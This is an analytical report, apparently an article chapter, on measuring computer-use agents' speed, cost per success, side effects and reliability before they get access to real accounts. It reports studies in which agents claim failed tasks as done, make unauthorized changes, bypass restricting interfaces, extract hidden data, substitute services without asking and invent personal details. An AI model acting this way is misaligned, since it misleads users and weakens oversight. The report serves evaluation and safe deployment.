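UI-TARS-1.5 had the highest completion rate, at 42.5%. Once efficiency counted, the best score fell to 17.4%, achieved by Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5. Abhyankar and colleagues mistakenly present both figures as one agent's result. They conclude that the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

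Step count is only a rough substitute for time, since one step can take a second or a minute. The grouped score also partly measures the harness, because an agent that can send only one action per turn can't match a human sequence that groups several actions together.

### Measuring seconds: cua-speedrun

Aggarwal and colleagues measure time directly in cua-speedrun, their benchmark from September 2026. The clock starts when the agent receives the instruction and stops when it finishes or reaches a limit, so the measured time excludes preparing the machine and grading the result. All agents work on the same kind of virtual machine.

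The table groups agents that tied on 50 OSWorld tasks and shows their scores on 52 of the longer tasks from OSWorld 2.0. All the scores include partial credit, so they aren't quite completion rates.

| Agent and reasoning effort | OSWorld | Time per task | Cost per task | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 | 35.3% |
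| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6% | 250 s | $0.22 | 59.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 89.6% | 101 s | $0.64 | 75.0% |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 | 28.5% |

On OSWorld, Kimi K3 took more than four times as long as GPT-6 Astra to reach the same score. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort matched Astra's best score in the same time for about 15% of the cost, so it looks like the obvious choice for short tasks. But on the long tasks its score was less than half of Astra's, so models that tie on OSWorld can still differ greatly in ability as well as in price.

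The fastest of these agents now work at about the pace of OSWorld's human testers, who took a median of 112 seconds per task. On the long tasks, Astra averaged about 21 minutes at extra-high effort, while a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours. But Astra's average includes attempts that didn't finish the task, so it isn't how long Astra takes to complete one.

More reasoning can make an agent faster. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low reasoning effort and 268 at medium, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations, so it made 56 calls to the model instead of about 33.

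Sending several actions at once also saves time. When the researchers limited Astra to one action per turn at extra-high effort, its score stayed the same but its time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. But the near-instant screenshots described earlier slowed Astra down. At low effort, its time per task rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds because it sometimes had to wait and ask for another screenshot.

### The cost of a finished task

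An agent that is cheap per attempt can be expensive if most of its attempts fail. A better measure is the cost per verified success:

```
cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of verified successes
                 = average cost per attempt / completion rate
```

"Verified" means that a checker or a person has confirmed the result. The cost of failed attempts stays in the total. Applied to the June results in *OSWorld 2.0*, the formula gives:

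| Model | Cost per attempt | Completion rate | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.4 | 20.6% | $351 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $22.3 | 8.3% | $269 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.5 | 13.0% | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.6 | 18.2% | $185 |
| Kimi 2.6 | $6.6 | 4.6% | $143 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | $3.8 | 2.8% | $136 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.4 | 4.6% | $52 |

Opus 4.8 spent about $7,800 on the 108 tasks and finished about 22 of them. At $52, MiniMax M3 was much cheaper, but it finished only five tasks. The $52 figure doesn't show what it would cost to complete the other 103, because the agent might fail them however often it tried.

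The cost of each additional success is more useful for choosing between two agents. Opus 4.8 costs $46.90 more per attempt than GPT-5.5 and finishes 7.6 more tasks out of every 100, so each extra completed task costs about $617.

These costs have fallen quickly. In Aggarwal and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra at extra-high effort cost about $8.18 per attempt and had a partial score of 76.9%. Claude Fable 5.1, which had a similar partial score, completed 41.7% of the tasks. If Astra also completes about 40%, each finished task costs roughly $20.

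The cost per success still leaves out the time someone spends checking the work and redoing what failed. If a person has to redo every failed task from the beginning, using the agent saves money only when:

```
a + v < p × h

a = cost of one attempt
v = cost of checking the result
p = completion rate
h = cost of having a person do the task
```

Suppose a skilled worker costs $60 an hour, so a 1.6-hour task costs $96. With GPT-5.5, p × h is about $12.50 and an attempt costs $25.50, so using the agent loses money even if checking is free. With MiniMax M3, p × h is about $4.40 and an attempt costs $2.40, which leaves $2 for checking. That pays for two minutes of the worker's time, far too little to inspect the result of such a long task. An agent that costs $8.18 per attempt and completes 40% of tasks leaves about $30, which pays for half an hour of checking.

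Paying a person to do simpler work costs much less. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which compares models by the cost of a correct result, estimates that a person handles a customer service task from τ-bench in six minutes for $2.06. An agent saves money on such a task only if it costs less than that.

When an agent leaves a task partly finished, its work can save a person time or add to it, depending on how easily the person can pick it up. Testers could measure this by giving people the unfinished work and timing how long they take to complete it.

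The agent with the lowest cost per success may also not have the lowest cost per task completed every time. When Li and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on business tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success, at $0.127, and GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth. When they instead divided the cost of all an agent's runs by the number of tasks it completed 20 times out of 20, GPT-5.4 had the lowest cost, followed by Astra and then Sol.

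*Claw-Eval* (2026), another benchmark of autonomous agents, does the same with three runs. GPT-5.4 completed 60.2% of the benchmark's general tasks in all three runs and GLM 5 Turbo completed 57.1%, but the cost per task completed in all three was $2.69 for GPT-5.4 and $0.58 for GLM 5 Turbo.

### Changes that the checker doesn't look for

A checker usually inspects only the part of the computer that the task is about, so it can miss side effects, which are changes the user didn't ask for. In the slide example, an agent that also deleted another file would still pass.

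Failed attempts can have side effects too. The builders of *LegacyWorld*, the benchmark of older Windows workflows, heard from experts in healthcare and administration that a failed run can leave lasting changes in files and records. Their harness therefore captures the state of the machine after every run, and they sort the runs into four outcomes instead of two. Asking whether the task is done and whether anything else has changed gives a simple scheme of this kind:

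| | Nothing else changed | Something else changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Task done** | The user can accept the result | The result is right, but there is damage to repair |
| **Task not done** | The user can simply start again | The user has to repair the damage before starting again |

An ordinary completion rate combines the two outcomes in each row.

The side-effect checks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which cover some of its tasks, are of eight kinds. They test whether the agent:

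- exposed a planted password or key;
- filled the disk or left large temporary files;
- damaged or deleted the user's documents;
- added a user to a group with high-risk permissions;
- left unexpected programs running;
- got around the restrictions that isolate an application;
- changed the rules about who can act as an administrator;
- left the screen open to access by other programs.

In one task, an agent uploaded a software project to GitLab, a code-hosting service, but included a file containing a secret key. In another, an agent that had to mix audio noticed that only about 398 MB of disk space remained, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files and ended up with no free space. A checker that looked only for the uploaded project or the finished audio would miss both problems.

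XLANG Lab doesn't report how often agents failed these eight checks, but it does count some related behavior over all 108 tasks. GPT-5.5 forcibly closed applications in 11 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 12. One agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored the program's warnings about recovering documents. Opus 4.7 made system-level changes in 35 tasks and GPT-5.5 in six. These counts indicate risk more than harm, because closing a frozen program may be the right thing to do.

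*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that work through software tools instead of a screen, and compared every change an agent made with what the user had authorized. Of 2,211 runs by 11 models, 15.2% included an unauthorized change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. At the 12.8% rate, an agent with an 80% completion rate would complete only about 70% of its tasks without an unauthorized change. The rate is probably lower in ordinary work, because the benchmark includes deliberate traps.

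Agents can avoid side effects without necessarily becoming less capable. A safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found 65 unsafe actions by agents on long tasks, none of them necessary for the task. About three-quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent didn't acknowledge any risk.

To find side effects, a tester can compare the machine before and after the attempt. Many harmless things also change, such as browser history and temporary files. Recording the changes made during a careful human run of the same task shows which ones to ignore. The comparison misses anything that has left the machine, so the tester also needs a log of sent messages and uploads.

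A verifier can also look for side effects by reading the trajectory. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* explains that the Universal Verifier does this in a separate step because nobody can list in advance all the ways a task might go wrong. A serious side effect almost always makes the outcome a failure, but it lowers the process score only in proportion to the damage. A judge that reads screenshots can find only what they show, so it can miss a disk that fills up without any visible sign.

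### Failures that agents report as successes

In the office test, Artificial Analysis told the agents to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Some of these attempts lost points on only one item, so the agent's report could still be mostly right.

Tests that count whole tasks give similar figures. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on Qwen 3.7-Plus on 361 OSWorld tasks. It failed 71 and claimed success on 64 of those. In the other seven, it ran out of steps or a content filter stopped it. It never declared that it had failed, but a separate stage had already refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks, so the agent had fewer occasions to give up.

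*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested a system in which several agents work in parallel, and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied coding agents in AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps.

| Test | Unsuccessful attempts | Share reported as done |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, office tasks | 400 that lost points | 87% |
| Kumar and colleagues, OSWorld | 71 | 90% |
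| *Beyond Sequential Interaction* | 125 | 89% |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | Not comparable | 76% |

The AppWorld figure covers only agents that state explicitly when they have finished.

A user who reads "done" needs to know what share of the agent's success claims are true. For Kumar and colleagues' agent, 267 of 331 were true, or 80.7%. The agent completed 80.3% of all its tasks, so a task it claimed to have completed was barely more likely to be complete than its average task. An agent that completes 98% of its tasks and reports every failure as a success makes false claims only 2% of the time, but its claims still don't help the user find the failures.

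Some false reports come from agents that fail without detecting it. Most of the lost points in the office test came from misreading the screen, and an agent can't report a misread number it hasn't detected. Agents on AppWorld sometimes looked up information, changed nothing and then claimed to have finished, particularly on easy tasks.

In other cases the agent notes the problem in its own reasoning. In one of Kumar and colleagues' runs, the agent wrote "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", yet reported that the task was done. Phrases such as "not working" appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, partly because the failed runs were longer. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate deception.

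The two causes need different remedies. An agent that misreads the screen needs a second way to check its work, such as reopening the saved file. An agent that knows about a problem could at least report it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that computer-use agents usually notice their mistakes but still complete only 19% of their tasks, because a screen gives less useful feedback than the automatic tests programmers use.

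### How to score an agent's reports

Suppose an agent files 100 expense claims and gets ten wrong. If it identifies those ten, the user only has to redo them. If it reports all 100 as done, the user has to check every claim to find the mistakes, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each. A user who doesn't check may not learn about the mistakes until a wrong payment has gone out.

An ordinary completion rate gives both agents 90%. A score that separates them could subtract a penalty for false reports:

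```
score = (C − L × F) / N × 100%

C = tasks completed and reported as completed
F = tasks not completed but reported as completed
L = harm from one false report, relative to the value of one completed task
N = number of tasks
```

An agent gets no credit for a failure it admits. It also gets no credit for completing a task but reporting the result as doubtful, because the user still has to check it. Correctly reporting that a task is impossible counts as a completion.

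Suppose agent A completes 86 of 100 tasks and falsely reports success on 13 of its 14 failures. Agent B completes 80 and falsely reports success on 4 of its 20 failures.

| Harm from a false report (L) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 80% |
| 1 | 73% | 76% |
| 3 | 47% | 68% |

Agent A is better only if a false report costs less than about 0.7 times what a completed task is worth.

Under this rule, an agent gains from claiming success only when its chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). If L is 4, the threshold is 80%. Kumar and colleagues' agent claimed success 331 times. With L at 4, its 267 correct claims would earn 267 points and its 64 false ones would lose 256, for a net score of 11.

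The right value of L depends on the task, since a false report about a desktop wallpaper matters less than one about a tax payment. Benchmark developers should therefore publish C and F so that readers can choose their own L. They also need a rule for vague warnings. An agent that ends every report with "please check my work" doesn't help the user find the errors, so only a report that names the missing or doubtful part should avoid the penalty.

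The same score could include side effects. If an agent reports that it has filled the disk, the user can free up space, so an attempt with an unreported side effect could count towards F even if the agent completed the task.

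## Deciding whether an agent is reliable enough for a real account

Failing a benchmark task does no lasting harm because the harness restores the virtual machine, but an agent can't take back a half-finished job application it has emailed to an employer from someone's account. Before giving an agent access to an account, a user therefore needs to know how often it fails on the user's own tasks and how much harm each kind of failure would do.

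### What a real account adds

| | Typical test machine | Real account |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | The agent starts logged in or needs no account | Passwords, codes sent to a phone, sessions that expire |
| Bot detection | None on copied websites | CAPTCHAs and blocked pages |
| Personal data | A few files made for the task | Years of emails, payments and contacts, much of it out of date |
| Payments and messages | Imaginary | Often impossible to take back |
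| Text from strangers | Usually harmless | Sometimes written to mislead the agent |
| After a mistake | The harness restores a snapshot | The mistake stays |

Login codes and bot checks make tasks harder, so a test that included them would give lower completion rates. A real account can't be reset after a failure, which doesn't change the completion rate but makes every failure more serious. Personal data can help, because an agent that can look up last Friday's food order doesn't have to ask what the user likes.

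Real accounts are hard to include in a test. Most OSWorld scores leave out the eight Google Drive tasks, which come closest to testing an agent on a real account. Epoch AI attributes the omission to the technical difficulty of using Google accounts.

A completion rate measured on harmless pages doesn't show how often an agent will follow hostile instructions in a page or an email instead of the user's. The share of attempts in which this happens needs to be measured separately.

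### Tasks that users choose themselves

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let people set the tasks. Each participant chose a Windows or Ubuntu cloud computer, added files or opened websites if they wanted to, and typed a request. Two anonymous agents then attempted it on identical machines. The participant watched both recordings, marked each attempt as correct or incorrect, and voted for the better agent.

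In total, 1,058 people took part, 821 of them paid crowd workers. After removing duplicates, off-topic requests and other unusable votes, the researchers kept 2,201 of 3,418 votes on 12 agents. The highest correct rate was 52.3%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so today's agents would surely do better, but the comparison with OSWorld is still informative:

| Agent | OSWorld-Verified | Computer Agent Arena |
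|---|---|---|
| CoAct-1 | 60.1% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | 52.0% |

CoAct-1 is 16 points ahead on the benchmark but 10 points behind on users' own tasks. The 10-point deficit is based on only 110 votes and could just about be chance, but the benchmark lead clearly didn't carry over. CoAct-1 does part of its work through code. Wang and colleagues found that it often used code where clicking would have worked better, and that its errors didn't show in the recording. Some of its correct work may not have shown either, and participants may have marked it as wrong.

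The researchers also separated 1,000 of the tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that didn't. One agent, UI-TARS-1.5, ranked higher on the similar tasks than on the others. A company whose work is nothing like OSWorld's tasks should expect agents to rank differently on that work.

Participants' requests averaged about 17 words, and many had no single right answer. Benchmark instructions tend to be more complete. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) cites an experiment in which 451 people replaced the simulated users in τ-bench, the customer service test. The simulated users were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more of the necessary information at the start.

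The agents could also ask the participant questions. Those that asked once or twice won more votes than those that never asked or asked more often. This may partly reflect which agents ask questions, since Claude Sonnet 4, the top-ranked agent, was among those that used them well. Still, most benchmarks don't let an agent ask questions, so they can't test whether it asks when it should.

The correct rate is more useful than the votes for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough for a real account, because participants sometimes preferred an agent that had failed but had understood the request and made good progress. That preference is reasonable on a cloud machine that nobody needs afterwards.

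### A desktop full of personal data

*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a computer set up to look as if someone has used it for years. Its fictional owner is Michael Scott, who manages a regional branch of a paper company in the television comedy *The Office*. He has 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and 679 calendar events, and is already logged in to 17 imitations of services such as Gmail, Uber and Chase Bank.

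The records are consistent across programs. For example, a trip to Philadelphia appears as a booking, two bank charges, a calendar entry, boarding passes, emails and chat messages. An agent can therefore combine them to work out facts that no single program contains.

The researchers read 2,749 requests from users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and turned some of them into 184 tasks. In one, the agent has to check that a colleague is in the contacts and then send her $100. In another, it has to work out how much the user usually tips on food deliveries. An AI judge checks an average of 6.5 criteria per task.

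| Model | Completion rate | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 7.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.7% | 7.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 66% of the tasks that involved one application but only 36% of those that involved seven or more. GPT-5.5 completed 4.5% of the tasks in the second group. For a user whose errands involve email, calendar, bank and chat, the results for tasks with many applications are therefore a better guide than the average.

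The two most common causes of failure were finishing too early (354 cases) and never opening an application that the task required (323). Agents invented personal data in only 31 cases, but on a real account these failures could be the worst, because a made-up detail in a tax return or insurance form can cause trouble long after the agent has finished.

Newer models do much better. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on 38 of the 184 tasks, chosen to represent the whole set, and it reached a partial score of 93.6%. This should be compared with Opus 4.6's partial score of 81.8%, not its completion rate of 55.4%. GPT-6 Astra's completion rate could fall anywhere in a wide range. About 42% of the tasks would be unfinished if each unfinished task missed one criterion of average weight, but only about 6% would be if each scored zero.

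MyPCBench has one user, who is American and famous. A model's training data may include information about his colleagues and habits, which it wouldn't include for an ordinary person. The benchmark also doesn't test logging in, since every service is open from the start.

### Live websites, up to the last click

For *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) paid 248 participants in the United States and Britain to label activities in their Chrome histories, which produced 2,380 descriptions. They screened these for accuracy, feasibility and login requirements, which left 696. An AI model combined some of these into 90 long tasks. The researchers wrote another 30 based on their own needs, and AI generated the other 80, which people then reviewed.

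Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of the 200 tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 33.5%. The tasks use live websites and typically involve comparing products in several shops or planning a trip. But the instructions average 272 words, 16 times as long as the requests in Computer Agent Arena. They are that long because an AI model rewrote them to name particular sites and add details such as zip codes, price ranges and search filters. Screening out tasks that required a login also removed much of what people would want an agent to do on their own accounts.

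*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents fill in real orders, bookings and applications in 153 tasks on 144 live websites. A person first completed each task and identified the network request that would make it final, such as the one that places the order. When an agent sends that request, the test software records its contents and blocks it. In all 153 human runs, the software blocked the right request and didn't interfere with ordinary browsing.

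Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks, at 33.3%. Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GLM-5 completed 24.2%. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks. GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5%, but its median run had four tool calls and no web traffic, so its score reflects quitting early more than an inability to use the websites.

Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures and found these causes, with more than one in some cases:

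| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Bot detection | 8 |
| Stopping before the final submission | 7 |
| Getting stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Choosing the wrong product | 4 |
| Repeating actions on a changing page | 3 |
| Inventing details for a form | 2 |

If the sample is typical and the agent would have completed every task that bot detection stopped, removing bot detection would raise its completion rate from 33% to about 54%. Removing the login problems as well would raise it to about 67%. Both estimates are generous, because an agent that gets past one obstacle can still fail later.

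A user's own browser might help with some of this. ClawBench started each run with a fresh browser profile, whereas a user is already logged in to many sites, and websites may be less likely to flag a browser they recognize. But ClawBench also excluded tasks that require a code sent to a phone, an identity check, or a payment the researchers couldn't safely block. Those requirements are common on the accounts people care about most.

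A pass in ClawBench also doesn't always mean the agent reached the last step. The published rates add up to about 215 passes, but only 111 runs triggered the block. Under the rules, an agent can also pass by stopping at a permitted point after completing every earlier step. On a real account, some of those passing runs would have ended before the agent placed the order.

The judge isn't perfect either. It agreed with people on 93% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts and 85% of GPT-5.4's. One of the "wrong product" cases looks doubtful. The task was to order a 20-piece box of chicken nuggets, and the agent put one in the cart, but the judge required two 10-piece boxes, as in the human run. The attempt failed anyway, because the agent didn't complete the checkout.

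### Mistakes that a real account would have kept

Several of the mistakes recorded in ClawBench would have mattered outside a test. When Zillow's bot detection stopped an agent from applying for an apartment, the agent went to a different rental site without asking. Other agents used DoorDash instead of Uber Eats. A user might have credit with Uber Eats and not want to give DoorDash their address.

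In another task, an agent gave the charity Make-A-Wish a phone number it had made up, which may belong to someone else. The judge passed the attempt, and a test that counts only completed tasks would record it as a success.

Agents also work around the interface meant to restrict them. XLANG Lab examined 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for *OSWorld 2.0*. In about a third of them, the agent bypassed the interface a user would see, and in about 14% it extracted hidden data from an application. This is often harmless on a test machine, but on a real account the agent may skip a confirmation page.

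### What a run of successes proves

Suppose an agent completes 100 trial tasks without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be about 3%. The 95% upper bound after n successes in a row is:

```
upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

(roughly 3/n when n is large)
```

At any failure rate above this bound, a clean run of n tasks would happen less than 5% of the time. The last column below assumes 20 tasks a day for five days:

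| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 14 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3 |

An agent that fails 1% of its tasks will fail about once every five days if it does 20 tasks a day. It also has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, so 100 successes in a row aren't enough to distinguish it from a much better agent.

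A few failures raise the upper bound on the failure rate less than people might expect. With one failure in 100 trials the bound is about 4.7%, and with two it is about 6.2%. A tester shouldn't restart the test after a failure in the hope of a clean run, because that invalidates the bound.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's future work. Running each of ten tasks ten times helps estimate pass^10, but it doesn't count as testing 100 different tasks.

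The bound is also weaker for any one type of task. If only ten of the 100 trials involve a payment and all ten succeed, the failure rate on payments could still be as high as 26%. Failed payments do the most harm, so the test needs to include more payments than a random sample of daily work would.

### A trial in stages

The following procedure lets a user or a company collect this evidence without risking much at the start.

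1. **Collect real tasks.** Write down everything the agent might do over two weeks, in the words people would actually use. Draw a random sample, then add extra tasks of the expensive types. Don't leave out the tasks that need a phone code.

2. **Sort the tasks by the harm of failure.** How hard a task is doesn't matter here. Sending a one-line email is easy, but nobody can recall it once the recipient has read it.

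| Harm | Examples | Access to allow at first |
|---|---|---|
| Low: easy to notice and undo | Sorting photos, drafting a reply | Work alone on files with a backup |
| Medium: takes time to repair | Moving appointments, editing a shared spreadsheet | Work alone, with a person checking every result |
| High: hard or impossible to undo | Paying, sending, publishing, deleting records | Prepare the action and wait for approval |

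3. **Run the tasks on a copy or a test account.** Fill it with realistic data, including old addresses and duplicate contacts, and reset it between attempts. Measure separately how often the agent follows text that didn't come from the user. An ordinary mistake happens only when the agent happens to make it, but a hostile sender can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of working at least once.

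4. **Give the agent read-only access to the real account.** Ask it questions whose answers somebody knows, such as which invoices are unpaid. This tests logging in, bot detection and the agent's handling of years of data. The account should enforce the restriction, since an instruction not to change anything depends on the agent obeying it. Reading has risks too, because an agent that can open other websites could pass on what it has read.

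5. **Let the agent act, with approval before irreversible steps.** At first, the agent can prepare each payment or message while a person completes it. This copies ClawBench's method of stopping at the last request, and shows what the agent would have done.

6. **Log every attempt.** Record whether the task was done, what a person had to correct and how long that took. The log should also include side effects and false reports, which a completion rate leaves out.

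7. **Widen access one type of task at a time.** Set the threshold for each type before the trial begins. After a serious mistake, go back a stage. Repeat part of the trial whenever the model, the harness or an important application changes.

A person using an agent to tidy a photo folder doesn't need all seven steps. A backup and an afternoon of watching it work may be enough. The full procedure makes sense for an account where the harm from one bad action could outweigh what the agent saves in a month.

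### Comparing two agents by expected loss

The agent with the higher completion rate isn't always the safer choice. It also matters what happens when each one fails:

```
expected loss per task = q1 × L1 + q2 × L2 + q3 × L3

q = share of tasks that end in each type of failure
L = cost of that type of failure
```

Suppose a user's time is worth $60 an hour. If the agent stops and admits that it couldn't do a task, the user spends five minutes doing it, which costs $5. A mistake that the user has to find and repair takes half an hour, or $30. An irreversible mistake costs $400. Over 1,000 tasks, two imaginary agents do as follows:

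| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 950 | 900 |
| Stopped and said so | 20 | 80 |
| Repairable mistakes | 20 | 18 |
| Irreversible mistakes | 10 | 2 |
| Expected loss | $4,700 | $1,740 |

Agent A completes 95% of its tasks and agent B completes 90%, but A's failures cost 2.7 times as much as B's. A would be the better choice only if an irreversible mistake cost less than $30.

A trial of normal size is too small to measure how often an agent makes irreversible mistakes, which is the number that matters most. Suppose agent A makes one on 1% of its tasks and agent B on 0.2%. In 100 tasks, A has a 37% chance of making none and B an 82% chance, so either could easily look perfect.

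A cautious user can put the upper bound on the mistake rate into the formula instead of the observed rate. After 100 trials without an irreversible mistake, the bound is 3%. If each mistake costs $400, the expected loss could be as high as about $12 per task, which is more than most small errands are worth. A payment card with a $50 limit reduces that to $1.50. Limiting the damage is often quicker than running the thousands of trials needed to show that such mistakes are very rare.

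### How far approval and undo can help

A supporter of early adoption could reply that these calculations are too strict. New employees are useful even though few people would let them make payments unsupervised. If a person approves every irreversible step, an agent that completes 90% or even 70% of its tasks may still save time.

This is a good argument, and the numbers support it under some conditions. Suppose each of the 1,000 tasks needs one approval, which takes 30 seconds and costs $0.50. A bad action the reviewer catches costs $5, the same as a task the agent didn't do.

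| Expected loss over 1,000 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | $4,700 | $1,740 |
| Reviewer catches 90% of irreversible mistakes | $1,645 | $1,529 |
| Reviewer catches half of them | $3,225 | $1,845 |

With an attentive reviewer, the riskier agent becomes almost as good as the careful one. With an inattentive reviewer, requiring approval still helps A, but reviewing B's actions costs more than it saves.

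So the benefit depends on the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, which will probably fall over time. If only 1% of A's requests are wrong, the reviewer sees about 99 good ones for every bad one and could easily stop reading closely. The reviewer may also rely on the agent's description of its next action. In the test of AI judges described earlier, people changed many of their grades after reading a judge's reasoning, so a confident summary from the agent may well influence a reviewer too.

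A company can directly measure the share of errors a reviewer catches by adding requests with known errors during the trial. If the reviewer catches 18 of 20, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 97%. Requests should show the actual recipient, amount and text, taken from the form instead of the agent's summary.

Approval also works only if the agent can't act without it. An agent that bypasses the visible interface may also bypass a confirmation page, so the bank or email service should hold the action until a person approves it. Some harm happens before the step people think to check. In the *OSWorld 2.0* example of the leaked key, a reviewer who looked only at the request to upload the project might have approved it.

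Undo helps differently, by making mistakes cheaper. Refundable bookings, saved document versions and a delay before sending emails make otherwise irreversible mistakes repairable. If half of A's ten irreversible mistakes became repairable, its expected loss without approval would fall from $4,700 to $2,850.

Being able to undo an action only helps if someone notices the mistake in time. A ten-second delay on an email is no use if the agent reports success and the user checks the next morning. The undo period therefore has to be longer than the time between the user's checks. No one can take back a leaked password or a message that someone has already read, so actions that risk either should need approval however well the trial went.
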